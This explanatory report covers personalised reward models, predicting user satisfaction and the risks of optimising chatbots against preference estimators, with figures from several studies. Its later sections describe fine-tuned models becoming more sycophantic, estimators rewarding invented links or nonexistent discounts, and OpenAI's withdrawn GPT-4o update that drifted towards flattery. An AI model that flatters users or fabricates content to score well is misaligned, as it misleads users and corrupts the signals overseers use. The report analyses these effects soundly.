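The pooled model beat both VPL and PAL by at least 5 points. P-GenRM did better than the pooled model, but it also writes out its reasoning before scoring, which could help even without personal information. The last row averages scores from 16 separately written sets of criteria and from the preferences of eight similar users. Similar users are a poor substitute for the person, since their preferences alone gave 66.9% and 57.7%.

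### A direct test of the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues designed *Reward Basis Decomposition*, published in November 2026, to separate shared tastes from individual ones. It uses the formula with w and δ and penalizes the shared and personal parts separately. Unlike LoRe, it allows negative weights, so one direction can represent both people who like a quality and people who dislike it.

Their main test used 200 English-speaking participants from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. A frozen reward model supplied embeddings of 4,096 numbers. The researchers kept all pairs from the same conversation turn in the same split, holding out 20% of turns for tuning and 20% for testing. They tried between 1 and 20 shared directions, with five random starts for each number.

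The new model predicted about 67% of test choices correctly, 3.0 percentage points more than the original reward model. LoRe, on the same corrected data, scored 3.2 points below the original. It predicted 99.5% of its training choices correctly but only 61% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training pairs.

The researchers then removed every personal deviation and compared the two versions. The deviations had lowered held-out accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, less than the 0.19-point spread between runs, so the whole improvement came from the shared part.

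Removing the penalty entirely, to check whether it had suppressed real differences, changed the result by −0.12 points. Restricting the test to the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250, didn't produce a gain either.

Adapting to new people gave a similar result. The researchers learned the shared part from 140 participants and fitted deviations for the other 60.

| Pairs from the new user | Shared weights only | With personal weights | Change (points) |
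|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 |

With five or ten preference pairs, the personal weights fitted noise. The shared weights alone beat the original reward model by 2.9 points on people who were not in the training data.

On PRISM, personal weights again produced no reliable gain across 15,754 held-out pairs from 1,029 participants. On both datasets, a person's own weights predicted their choices about as well as a randomly chosen stranger's did.

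### Could the method have found personal tastes?

Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who liked and disliked different combinations of ten qualities, and had them all judge the same pool of 1,200 answers. The users disagreed about which answer was better in 37% of the pairs.

On one split of these data, shared weights correctly predicted 52% of choices, while a user's own weights predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own weights beat another user's weights by 40 percentage points. The same gap was about zero on PRISM and Community Alignment.

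They also planted a taste in PRISM's real answer embeddings. They removed the existing preference along one direction, then split users into a group that liked that direction and a group that disliked it. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM therefore has enough data to detect a taste of this kind.

The taste planted in the artificial users was strong and simple, with two groups wanting exactly opposite things. Even so, the method matched only about half of these users to their own weights rather than someone else's. The tests rule out large, simple differences between people that the estimator could have learned, but not every lasting difference.

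The shared weights also depend on the dataset. When the researchers split 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves, weights learned from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as weights learned from that other half. But weights learned on PRISM reached only 59.8% accuracy on Community Alignment, below the original reward model's 63.6%. A pooled model may therefore work well for new people from the same panel but still need new data for a different product.

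### Simulated gains from knowing the user

Fradkin and colleagues got a much more optimistic result. They used their choice model, fitted to Arena votes, to simulate routers that pick among ten chatbots' answers to each of 4,916 prompts. They drew 1,000 artificial users from the estimated distribution of tastes and compared each router with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single chatbot for the average user in this set.

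| Router | Win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average gain (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the prompt, picks from ten chatbots | 54% | 0.25 |
| Knows the prompt, picks from ten Gemini answers | 56% | 0.32 |
| Knows the prompt and the user's tastes, picks from ten Gemini answers | 61% | 0.55 |
| Knows the prompt and the user's tastes, picks from ten chatbots | 65% | 0.81 |

Here, "knows the prompt" means that the router uses the prompt and all ten answers, but with average tastes instead of the user's own. Adding the user's tastes accounts for 0.56 of the 0.81-logit gain, or 69%. A variety of chatbots helps only when the router has the user's tastes. With average tastes, ten answers from Gemini are slightly better than one from each of ten chatbots.

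A real platform would have to learn those tastes. In a second simulation, 200 users compared two answers in each round, one from the chatbot that currently seemed best for them and one from another chatbot. After ten comparisons, the router learning from these choices had closed 29% of the utility gap between a router that used only the prompt and one that also used information about the user. After forty, it had closed 58% of the gap and beat Gemini 60% of the time.

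A router can choose answers that suit a user well even when it estimates many of the user's individual tastes poorly. When Fradkin and colleagues estimated tastes from 40 choices between randomly paired chatbots, the average correlation between estimated and true tastes was only 0.39. But if a router learns that a user dislikes emoji, it can avoid the chatbots' most emoji-heavy answers, even if it has no estimate of the user's taste in headings.

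Generating ten answers to show one takes a lot of compute. A router avoids this by choosing a chatbot before seeing any answers, but it won only 54% of the time, even with the prompt and 40 past choices. With perfect knowledge of the user's tastes, it won 56%. The same chatbot's answers to one prompt vary a lot, so much of the 65% win rate comes from seeing the answers before choosing.

Giving the chatbot instructions that describe the user's tastes may take fewer resources. On a smaller set of 100 prompts, Gemini with up to four such instructions beat its default answers 68% of the time. Instructions based on 40 comparisons recovered 63% of the utility gain from instructions based on the user's true tastes. Links made up 42% of the gain from the true-taste instructions, which is a weakness because the choice model gives a broken or invented link the same value as a working one.

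In all these simulations, the same choice model creates the artificial users and scores the results, and no new people judged the answers. If the model misrepresents what people like, the results contain the same error.

### Separate leaderboards for 115 people

Gârbacea and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots separately for each of 115 Arena users, and their results seem to offer more direct evidence that people differ. With Bradley–Terry scores, the users' individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking (95% interval −0.01 to 0.10). They conclude that the overall ranking is actively misleading for most users.

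Each ranking is based on few votes. The average user submitted 59 different prompts, and if each led to one vote, each chatbot appeared in about six. A chatbot with a 60% chance of winning each vote would win fewer than half of six votes about 18% of the time and exactly half about 28% of the time. A user with 25 votes, the minimum for inclusion, has only two or three per chatbot.

We can estimate how far this noise would lower the correlation if everybody had the same tastes. Suppose the chatbots' true utilities have a standard deviation of 0.6 logits. A chatbot 0.6 logits above the average would then beat an average one 65% of the time. Six votes give each chatbot's score a standard error of at least 0.8 logits, which is larger than the spread in true utilities. The correlation between one user's ranking and the true ranking would be roughly 0.5, so users with identical tastes would appear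 to disagree a great deal.

The correlation with Elo ratings is 0.43 (interval 0.39 to 0.48), which is close to what noise alone would produce. It also shows that the 0.04 can't mean people's tastes are unrelated to the average, because the votes clearly contain a shared ranking that Elo ratings capture.

One possible reason for the difference is shrinkage. Elo starts every chatbot at 1,000 points, and a first win against an equally rated rival adds only 16, so chatbots with few votes stay near the middle. An unpenalized Bradley–Terry fit can put a chatbot that won its only vote at the top. Gârbacea and colleagues instead suggest that Bradley–Terry scores are more sensitive to individual tastes. An analyst could test this by randomly splitting each person's votes in half and comparing the rankings from the two halves. If those rankings correlate at no more than 0.04, the low correlation with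 everyone else is weak evidence that tastes differ.

Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' chatbot scores from the topics and style of their prompts. For Elo ratings, their error was 35% lower than when they used the average ratings as the prediction for every user. For Bradley–Terry scores, it was 12% lower. But the test had only 18 users, and the researchers chose their neural networks' design using those same users' results, so the improvement is probably smaller for new users.

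### Why the simulated gains are larger than the measured ones

The simulations assume that a user's tastes stay the same from prompt to prompt. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that Arena's votes can't show whether this is true, and if tastes do vary, a platform can learn little from past choices.

The middle column of the table below gives the gain from including a table in an answer only for users whose lasting taste favours one, compared with always including it. It uses the Arena estimates for tables, which have a mean of 0.16 logits and a spread of 0.78. The last column uses an invented example in which shared and personal tastes each contribute a spread of 1 logit to the gap between two answers. Given only the shared part, an estimator would predict 65% of choices correctly, similar to the pooled result on PRISM.

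| Share of the personal variance that lasts | Gain from personalising tables (logits) | Pairwise accuracy when the lasting part is known |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.24 | 73% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 69% |
| 25% | 0.09 | 67% |
| 10% | 0.04 | 66% |
| 0% | 0 | 65% |

A set of single votes from different people fits every row equally well. The simulations correspond to the top row. They can show how valuable stable tastes of this size would be and how quickly a platform could learn them, but not whether people have them.

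Held-out tests on the same people can limit how much of the variation could be lasting. If each pick in Community Alignment produced three pairs, the typical participant in Eldagla and colleagues' test had about 45 picks for training, slightly more than the 40 comparisons that closed most of the gap in the simulation. If all of the variation lasted, the personal weights should have improved accuracy noticeably. Accuracy instead changed by −0.07 points, which fits much better with the lower rows, where even perfect knowledge of the lasting part adds little.

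Two other differences could explain some of the contrast. The estimator on the simulated platform starts with the correct list of features, the exact distribution of tastes and the right formula for choices, whereas a real estimator has to learn all three. The answers that people choose between also differ. In Community Alignment, the longer answer won only 50.8% of held-out pairs, while length is one of the strongest predictors of choices on Arena and PRISM. If Community Alignment's answers seldom differ in tables, emoji or links, its participants could have lasting tastes in these features that never affected their choices.

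So the held-out tests show only that this estimator, with these embeddings and this many choices, couldn't use any stable tastes people may have. On PRISM, for example, tastes in length seemed partly stable, yet weights fitted separately to each half of a person's conversations barely agreed.

A better test would bring the same people back on different days and show them answers that differ in the features Arena voters disagree about. Researchers would fit weights to each person's choices in the early sessions, then predict that person's later choices using their own weights, a stranger's weights and the pooled weights. They wouldn't need hundreds of choices from everyone, because ten pairs in which exactly one answer has a table contain about as much information about a person's taste for tables as 90 ordinary Arena pairs.

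## Turning relative scores into predictions of satisfaction

The rail company can use an estimator trained on pairs to predict which of two drafts a user will probably choose, but not whether the user will be content with that draft. In the table's example, an answer with a utility of zero is just acceptable.

| Request | Utility of A | Utility of B | Users who choose A over B | Users who would reject both if they could |
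|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for a connection missed abroad | −1 | −3 | 88% | 71% |
| Time of the next train | 3 | 1 | 88% | 4% |

Users choose A equally often in both cases, and pairwise training doesn't determine the per-request constant that would distinguish them. If the analyst centres each request's scores on zero, A gets +1 both times, even though for the missed connection it is only the better of two poor answers.

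Pairwise preferences don't show how high a response must score to satisfy a user. Analysts can estimate that threshold by letting users reject both answers, collecting some absolute ratings, or training one model on both ratings and pairwise preferences.

### A zero point from rejected answers

Rho and Lee define an answer's score as the log-odds that a user picks it rather than rejecting every answer. In the example, answer A scores −1 for the missed connection, so users would accept it 27% of the time if it were the only answer offered. It scores 3 for the next train, so they would accept it 95% of the time.

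Frick and colleagues apply the same idea to whole chatbots. Their model includes an imaginary "bad" chatbot with a score of zero. The lower the two real chatbots score on a prompt, the higher the predicted chance of a "both bad" vote. A separate number for each prompt sets how often voters declare a tie. This lets them fit the model to every vote, including those without a winner. Of the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied, 17.0% were "both bad" and 18.7% were ties.

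This repair works only if users keep the same threshold for rejecting answers. Suppose two equally good answers each win 45% of the time, and users reject both 10% of the time. Each answer then has a utility of ln(0.45/0.10) = 1.50. If users become more demanding and reject the same two answers 20% of the time, the utility falls to ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.69. That increase in rejections would take about six months at the rate Chen and colleagues measured on Arena, 1.71 percentage points a month. Users may also accept an answer that doesn't satisfy them, so a positive score doesn't guarantee satisfaction.

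*PerSPL* (2026) derives a reference point for each user from pairs alone. It assigns 1 to each answer the user chose and 0 to each one they rejected, then fits a curve to these labels that never falls as the answer's score rises. The reference point is the lowest score at which the curve reaches one half. The method then treats unpaired answers as good if they fall high enough on the curve, treats them as bad if they fall low enough, and leaves out the rest. This can produce more training data, but the reference point doesn't mark where satisfaction begins. Every pair has one chosen answer, however bad both are, so a user who has seen only useless answers still gets a reference point somewhere among their scores.

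### A sample of absolute ratings

A company can instead ask some users whether they were content and relate their replies to the estimator's scores. Suppose 40% of users are content with answers that score 0, and 70% with answers that score 2. A logistic curve through those two points is

P(content) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.41 − 0.63 × score))

It reaches 50% at a score of 0.65, which the company could use as its cut-off. With 100 ratings at each of the two scores, the percentages have margins of error of nearly 10 points, so the cut-off would be rough.

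A single curve also assumes that a score means the same thing for every request. In the first table, A's centred score is +1 in both cases, but users would accept A 27% of the time in one and 95% in the other. A curve fitted to equal numbers of both would predict about 61%, which is off by about 34 percentage points in each case. Adding features of the request to the curve can correct this. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing answers when people disagree, has a mathematical guarantee that covers direct ratings, but it treats satisfaction scores derived from pairs as estimates that need checking against data.

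People also use rating scales differently. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, correct for this with each user's past ratings, in two ways:

- **Shifting the mean.** If a language model predicts ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4 for someone whose past ratings average 4.2, the method adds 1.2 to each and rounds to get 3, 4, 4 and 5.
- **Matching the distribution.** The method ranks a user's predicted ratings and replaces them with ratings in that user's usual proportions. If the user gave a 5 to 60% of past answers, the top 60% of predictions become 5s.

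Both corrections assume that the new answers are about as satisfying as the old ones. A company that applied them separately to each version of its chatbot would find similar averages even if one version were much worse. To compare chatbots, Wang and colleagues therefore apply the conversion from the original answers unchanged to the new ones, so the average can rise or fall.

### PAIRSAT trains on ratings and pairs together

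*PAIRSAT* (Fainman, Solomon and Mokryn, 2025) combines a small set of satisfaction labels with a larger set of preferences. The labels are typically "satisfied", "neutral" and "dissatisfied", and they are expensive to collect (Mokryn, 2025, *Lab Celebration*). The method has four steps.

1. **Read the conversation.** ModernBERT, a language model that turns text into numbers, produces an embedding.
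2. **Predict a bounded score.** A small network turns the embedding into a score between −1 and 1.
3. **Compute two losses.** For a labelled conversation, the regression loss grows as the score moves away from the label. For a preference pair, the ranking loss encourages a higher score for the accepted conversation than for the rejected one.
4. **Update one model.** Each training step draws examples from both kinds of data and adjusts the same weights to reduce both losses.

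The satisfaction labels set the absolute level of the scores. If the ranking loss depends only on the difference between two scores, it is the same for 0.8 and 0.6 as for −0.6 and −0.8. A similar conversation with a label can show which of these is right. The preference pairs supply many more examples of what makes one conversation better than another.

Fainman's code for PAIRSAT uses conversations labelled for satisfaction, from datasets such as MultiWOZ, which covers tasks like booking hotels and trains, and preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The baselines include GPT models prompted with and without examples. PAIRSAT outperformed the baselines that learned only from satisfaction labels, so preferences can help even when they come from a different kind of conversation.

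That difference also limits what the scores mean, because a label on a hotel booking is little help in judging where a conversation about a medical worry belongs on the scale. The ranking loss can distort the scale too, since it may push an answer towards "dissatisfied" when the user liked it but preferred another. A developer who needs absolute predictions should therefore check them against labels from the service where the model will run, as well as confirming that joint training improves accuracy on the original labels.

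### Language models overestimate satisfaction

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well language models recognise satisfied and dissatisfied users. The models judge one answer at a time, whereas UXBench Pro compares pairs of answers. UXBench uses 1,000 answers that drew positive feedback and 1,000 that drew negative feedback, all from logs that users of a Chinese AI assistant had agreed to share.

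All 26 models leaned towards predicting "satisfied". The researchers also trained their own model on 17,106 answers from the same kind of logs that had explicit feedback. The last column below follows from the two before it.

| Judge | Accuracy | Positive cases recognised | Negative cases recognised | Share judged satisfied (true share 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% | 94% |
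| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% | 64% |
| Model trained on feedback | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% | 55% |

The trained model's main advantage is that it detects more dissatisfied users. Three customer-service professionals scored 66–74% on 50 cases each. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 13 points, so we can't tell whether the model is better than they are.

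The models may miss dissatisfaction because its causes are often matters of taste. When Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the reasons for the negative cases, 34% were about wordiness or repetition and only 11% were factual errors. Finer rating scales didn't help. With scales of four to seven points, three leading models recognised only 43–59% of the negative cases. Asking the judge to infer the user's expertise, goal, mood and preferred style before giving a verdict raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across five models. The prompt added no information about the user, so the gain came from better use of the conversation.

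Most services have far more satisfied than dissatisfied users, whereas the benchmark is split evenly between the two. In Wang and colleagues' data, about 16% of answers received a rating of 3 or lower out of 5. If the recognition rates in the table held for 1,000 answers with that mix, the trained model would catch 116 of the 160 disappointing answers and wrongly flag 150 others. Claude Opus 4.7 would catch 98 and wrongly flag 92. Their accuracies would be 81% and 85%, while calling every answer satisfying would score 84%. The models' tendency to predict satisfaction may therefore be partly a reasonable guess about ordinary users, even though it lowers their benchmark scores.

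The trained model would also report that 27% of users were dissatisfied instead of 16%. A company can correct this average if it knows the error rates from a labelled sample. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share flagged, then divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

(26.6% − 17.9%) / (72.4% − 17.9%) = 16%

This corrects the average without identifying which users were dissatisfied.

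Without such a correction, the estimated level depends heavily on the judge. Hong and colleagues had several models assess DeepSeek R1's new answers to requests that had previously gone badly. GPT-5.2 rated 33.5% of them good, the trained model 39.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 93.3%. No users rated these answers, so we don't know which figure is closest to what users would have said.

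Judging satisfaction is harder still in specialised work. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked researchers what they liked and disliked about personalised research reports and the steps that led to them. The test matched each disliked item with two liked ones. Four language models had the same context as the researchers, including the researchers' papers, but predicted their reactions no better than always guessing "liked", which is right two thirds of the time. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* found that content-quality scores for the AI summaries above search results correlated only weakly with users' reported satisfaction. A method that also used behaviour on the page predicted satisfaction better than methods that used only the query and summary.

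### What a user's past ratings add

Wang and colleagues studied conversations in Chinese about planning recipes, gifts, travel and how to learn a skill. Participants rated every answer from 1 to 5. The test covers 6,474 answers and 90 users, and it holds out one type of task at a time. For example, to predict someone's ratings of travel advice, the evaluator can use that person's ratings of recipe plans but not of other travel advice.

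In their evaluator, a language model first writes a memory of the user. This includes the user's average rating, how often they gave each rating, what separated a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5, and their specific requirements and preferred formats. The model then uses this memory to predict a rating for the new answer, and the researchers adjust that prediction to match the distribution of the user's past ratings.

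| Method | Information about the user | Correlation with ratings | F1 for dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric learned from labelled conversations | None | 0.131 | 0.296 |
| General judge with the highest correlation | None | 0.207 | 0.221 |
| Ratings of the most similar past answers | Past ratings | 0.328 | 0.236 |
| Evaluator with written memory | Profile, past conversations and ratings | 0.360 | 0.366 |

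The first row is an imitation of SPUR, the rubric method that Lin and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024. GPT-4 built the original rubric from up to three reasons for each thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The imitation used a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and judged single answers, so its low score isn't a fair test of the original.

Reusing the ratings of similar past answers, without a written memory, closes 79% of the gap in correlation between the best general judge and the full evaluator. Much of this gain probably comes from knowing whether a person rates generously or strictly, which improves a correlation across users even if it doesn't help predict which answers that person liked. Subtracting each user's average from both the real and predicted ratings would separate the two effects.

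The memory helps more with finding dissatisfaction. If 16% of answers are dissatisfying, flagging every answer gives an F1 score of 0.28, and most of the general judges did no better. The evaluator improves on this with an F1 score of 0.366, but its correlation of 0.360 accounts for only 13% of the variation in ratings. A stronger model also helps. On a subset of 20 users, replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.4-mini raised the correlation from 0.338 to 0.421.

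Wang and colleagues then used the evaluator to compare seven chatbots on 300 requests. Its average predicted rating ranged from 4.43 for MiniMax M2.7 to 4.81 for Kimi K2.6. The intervals around these averages account for uncertainty from the choice of users but not for the evaluator's errors. The benchmark can therefore help developers decide which chatbots to test on people, as Wang and colleagues recommend, but it can't replace those tests.

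### Conversation features in the Alexa Prize

In *Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Real Conversations*, Conforto-López, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026) predicted the ratings that Alexa users gave after talking to one team's chatbot in an Amazon competition. The data contain about 13,000 spoken conversations on subjects such as sport, films and science, each rated from 1 to 5.

The simplest predictor uses the number of turns and six yes-or-no flags from a small language model:

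- the user doesn't seem to realise that they are talking to a chatbot
- the user is angry
- the user gives long, meaningful replies
- the chatbot repeats itself or won't change the subject
- the user makes toxic comments
- the user repeatedly corrects the chatbot

Two other predictors use the text. One is a panel of small language models that rates each reply using the previous few messages as context, and the other is a larger language model that takes the whole conversation as input. The researchers trained both on the users' ratings.

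| Inputs | Correlation on about 1,300 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Larger language model | 0.264 |
| Length and six flags | 0.308 |
| Panel of small models | 0.325 |
| Length, flags and panel | 0.387 |
| All of the above | 0.404 |

Seven simple features do nearly as well as the panel, and the two together provide almost all of the final accuracy. The larger language model adds only 0.017, and its contribution wasn't statistically significant in cross-validation. Conforto-López and colleagues didn't test the seven features separately, so the results don't show whether length, anger or repetition matters most. Most of the flags describe how the user reacted, so they are better for auditing finished conversations than for choosing an answer. The test leaves out conversations with fewer than five turns, although the shortest ones often had extreme ratings.

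Before training, the larger model mostly predicted ratings of 2 and 3 and never gave a 5. This is the opposite of the positive lean in UXBench. Conforto-López and colleagues suggest that the model was comparing a 2023 chatbot with better modern ones. Correlation doesn't detect this kind of error, because it stays the same when every prediction is lowered by one point. A service that wants to know how many users are satisfied should also compare the average prediction with the average rating.

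### Why the user and the task matter more here

A strict user or a difficult request lowers the predicted satisfaction with a single answer, but this effect cancels out when an estimator ranks two answers. This is why past ratings can be so useful for predicting satisfaction, and why personal weights on PRISM reduced the error in predicted ratings without improving the ranking of answers.

It also makes average satisfaction by user type a poor measure of answer quality. In the example below, answer quality and the user's threshold are both in logits, and the chance that the user is satisfied depends on the difference between them.

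| User type | Quality of answers | Threshold | Content users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 1.5 | 0 | 82% |
| Business travellers | 1.5 | 1 | 62% |
| First-time users | 0.5 | −1 | 82% |

Business travellers get the same quality of answers as commuters but are harder to please. First-time users get worse answers but expect less, so their satisfaction looks fine. A company that looked only at the last column would try to fix the chatbot for business travellers and overlook first-time users, who get the worst answers.

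Average satisfaction can fall even when satisfaction rises in every group. Suppose a new version raises satisfaction from 82% to 85% among commuters and from 62% to 66% among business travellers. If business travellers also grow from 20% to 60% of these users, the average falls from 78% to 74%.

Feedback buttons are a further complication because groups of users may differ in who clicks them. Of the thumbs ratings in Anthropic's data for Claude, 75.7% were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns against comparing these rates with ordinary use because users choose whether to rate answers.

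A pooled estimator may also predict satisfaction poorly for small groups, because most of its training data come from other people. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups users with similar preferences and combines group predictions with individual ones. This improved predictions for emotional support conversations overall, and particularly for underrepresented groups.

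A group may be dissatisfied because it gets worse answers or because it has higher standards, and better predictions still don't show which. To find out, the company can have people from every group rate the same answers, which shows how their standards differ. To test whether a new version is better for one group, it can ask that group's members to choose between old and new answers to the same requests, because a person's threshold for satisfaction doesn't affect which answer they prefer.

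## Using the estimator to select or train responses

Suppose the rail company has an estimator that puts 75% of pairs of answers in the right order. The company now uses it to choose what users see, either by scoring several drafts and sending the highest-scoring one or by training the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The 75% is then a poor guide to how good the answers will be. Selecting for high scores favours answers that the estimator overrates, and a chatbot trained this way may begin to write answers unlike any in the estimator's training data.

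### How selection favours the estimator's errors

A draft's score is its true utility plus an error, so the top-scoring draft tends to be both better than average and overrated. The table assumes that utilities and errors follow independent normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1 logit, which gives the 75% above. All figures are in logits above the average draft.

| Number of drafts | Average score of the chosen draft | Its average true utility |
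|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

Selection helps in this example, and the company could halve the scores to get accurate forecasts. But that correction works only if the errors are similar for every kind of draft. Suppose one draft in 100 promises a discount that doesn't exist, and the estimator adds 5 logits for it because users liked real discounts. If the recorded answers have this flaw at the same rate, it affects only about 2% of pairs and hardly changes pairwise accuracy. But a set of 100 drafts has a 63% chance of including at least one with the flaw, and the extra 5 logits will usually put that draft first. Training on the scores can do more damage than selection because it can make the chatbot produce the flaw much more often.

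Training can also lead a chatbot to write responses for which the estimator has little evidence. In the Arena data that Fradkin and colleagues used, only about a tenth of answers are longer than 1,700 tokens. The data contain little evidence about whether users want 5,000-token answers, but an estimator with a positive weight on length rewards a chatbot for writing them.

### Testing trained models on the people who supplied the preferences

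PRISM-X tested whether training on people's recorded choices produces a chatbot that the same people prefer two years later. Kirk and colleagues compared four models:

- a generic model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no changes
- a pooled model, which is the same Llama after further training on all PRISM participants' preferences
- a personal model, which had similar training but also learned ten "soft tokens" for each participant, meaning lists of numbers that the software inserts before the prompt
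- a profile model, which had no extra training but received either the participant's demographics or those plus a summary that GPT-4o wrote from their survey and past choices

Each person's soft tokens are a mixture of components shared by everyone, much like personal weights on shared reward directions.

The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs without first fitting a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss with this utility for an answer:

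U = β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

The constant β controls how far the new model can move from the original. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer 50 times as likely while leaving the other answer's probability unchanged, the utility gap between the two is 0.39 logits. The chatbot is therefore its own estimator, so any errors in what it learns about preferences directly affect what it writes.

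The 530 participants came from 52 countries. Each had four sets of conversations: about anything they liked, about their values, about something controversial, and about their emotional wellbeing, a subject that PRISM hadn't covered. For each subject, they wrote one prompt, picked the best of four anonymous answers, and talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. The researchers shuffled the models' positions and gave them new labels each time.

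| Model | Share of picks for best opening answer | Rating compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) | Rankings in which it beat the generic model | Weekly price compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.78 | 59% | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | 58% | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Profile | 17.7% | −3.61 | 43% | −$0.22 |

Pooled training accounts for three quarters of the personal model's lead in ratings. Learning each person's preferences added 1.46 points, about 7% of the typical variation in one person's ratings. In the rankings, the personal model beat the pooled one 51% of the time (interval 49–53%). This fits the earlier finding that personal weights did not improve predictions on PRISM. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already adapt to people through their prompts, since people who ask similar questions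 may like similar answers.

The fine-tuned models' lead was about as large on emotional wellbeing as on the other subjects. It also persisted over two years in which participants came to use AI much more. Of these participants, 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

The profile model's poor result is weaker evidence against profiles in general, because the researchers used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts. Commercial chatbots may use profiles better. But in this test, participants were less likely to pick the profile model's opening answer when it had 70 billion parameters than when it had 8 billion.

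### How much of the lead comes from length

The pooled and personal models' opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the profile model. Participants tended to pick longer answers, so Kirk and colleagues repeated their analysis, adjusting for length.

| Lead over the generic model | Before adjusting for length | After adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Personal model, rating points | 5.78 | 3.26 |
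| Pooled model, rating points | 4.33 | 2.54 |
| Personal model, odds of being the opening pick | 1.46 times | 1.14 times |
| Pooled model, odds of being the opening pick | 1.31 times | 1.02 times |

Length accounts for about two fifths of each model's lead in ratings. For opening picks, measured in logits, it accounts for about two thirds of the personal model's lead and nearly all of both the pooled model's lead and the profile model's disadvantage.

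The opening picks are the cleaner test because, in a full conversation, people may write more to a chatbot they like and get more text back, so length can be a result of preference as well as a cause. But even the adjusted opening picks don't separate padding from useful detail. The answers were also short, as in PRISM, with the longest average only about 60 words.

### Traits that people rewarded

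Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score each conversation from 1 to 10 for four traits. Fine-tuned models were more specific, more sycophantic (they flattered and agreed more than was warranted) and more relationship-seeking (they behaved more like a friend than a tool). They were slightly less opinionated, but that didn't affect ratings. The last column of the table shows each increase multiplied by the rating points associated with it.

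| Property | Increase with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Rating points in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The totals add up to 6.0 points. On average, participants rated the two fine-tuned models 6.9 points above the other two, so these four properties could account for most of the gap. These are associations, and another trait that GPT-5.4 didn't score could explain some of them. If they are causal, a developer could undo the increases in sycophancy and relationship-seeking and still keep almost three quarters of the gap.

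Average scores may also understate what happens in long conversations. When either the participant or the model wrote a more sycophantic message, the other tended to be more sycophantic in the next one. These effects were small, but they reinforced each other.

### When the estimator marks its own recommendations

Unlike PRISM-X, the steering simulation by Fradkin and colleagues collected no new human judgments. They drew 100 sets of tastes from their choice model of Arena votes and turned each into instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, such as to keep answers short or leave out emoji. The same choice model then predicted that users would prefer the steered answers to the default ones 68% of the time, with an average gain of 1.1 logits.

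When scored by the average user's tastes, the steered answers won 49% of the time, and when scored by another user's tastes, their average gain was about zero. The instructions therefore tailored the answers to particular users' estimated tastes. Because the same weights produced both the instructions and the scores, these comparisons don't show that the estimates are right.

Links account for 42% of the gain and show the problem most clearly. A user whose taste for links is one spread above the mean has a weight of 1.44 logits, so the model predicts that this user will choose an answer with a link over an otherwise identical one 81% of the time, even if the link is broken. Links were rare in the Arena answers, and chatbots usually added them without being told to match a user's taste. A chatbot told to include links could invent some, so the value of a link in past answers may not carry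 over to steered ones.

Fradkin and colleagues tested how much the result depends on links. The predicted win rate falls to 65% if links are worth half as much and to 61% if they are worth nothing. Steering therefore looks useful even without links, but the other gains have the same weakness. Most come from emoji, tables and length, and adding a table raises the predicted score whatever the table contains. The 68% is still a forecast that has not been checked against new human votes.

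### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on real users before releasing it, but with measures much like those it had trained on. According to OpenAI, it measured side-by-side preferences, patterns of use and the same kind of thumbs ratings it had used for the update's new reward signal. If flattery raises thumbs ratings, it can raise both the reward and the trial result.

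The company's early explanation was that several changes that each looked beneficial on their own had combined to weaken the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. In an invented example of how this can happen, an honest answer has a main reward of 2.0 and a thumbs score of 0.2, while a flattering answer has 1.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs score is added with a weight of 0.5, the honest answer wins by 2.10 to 1.95. If the weight is 1, the flattering answer wins by 2.4 to 2.2.

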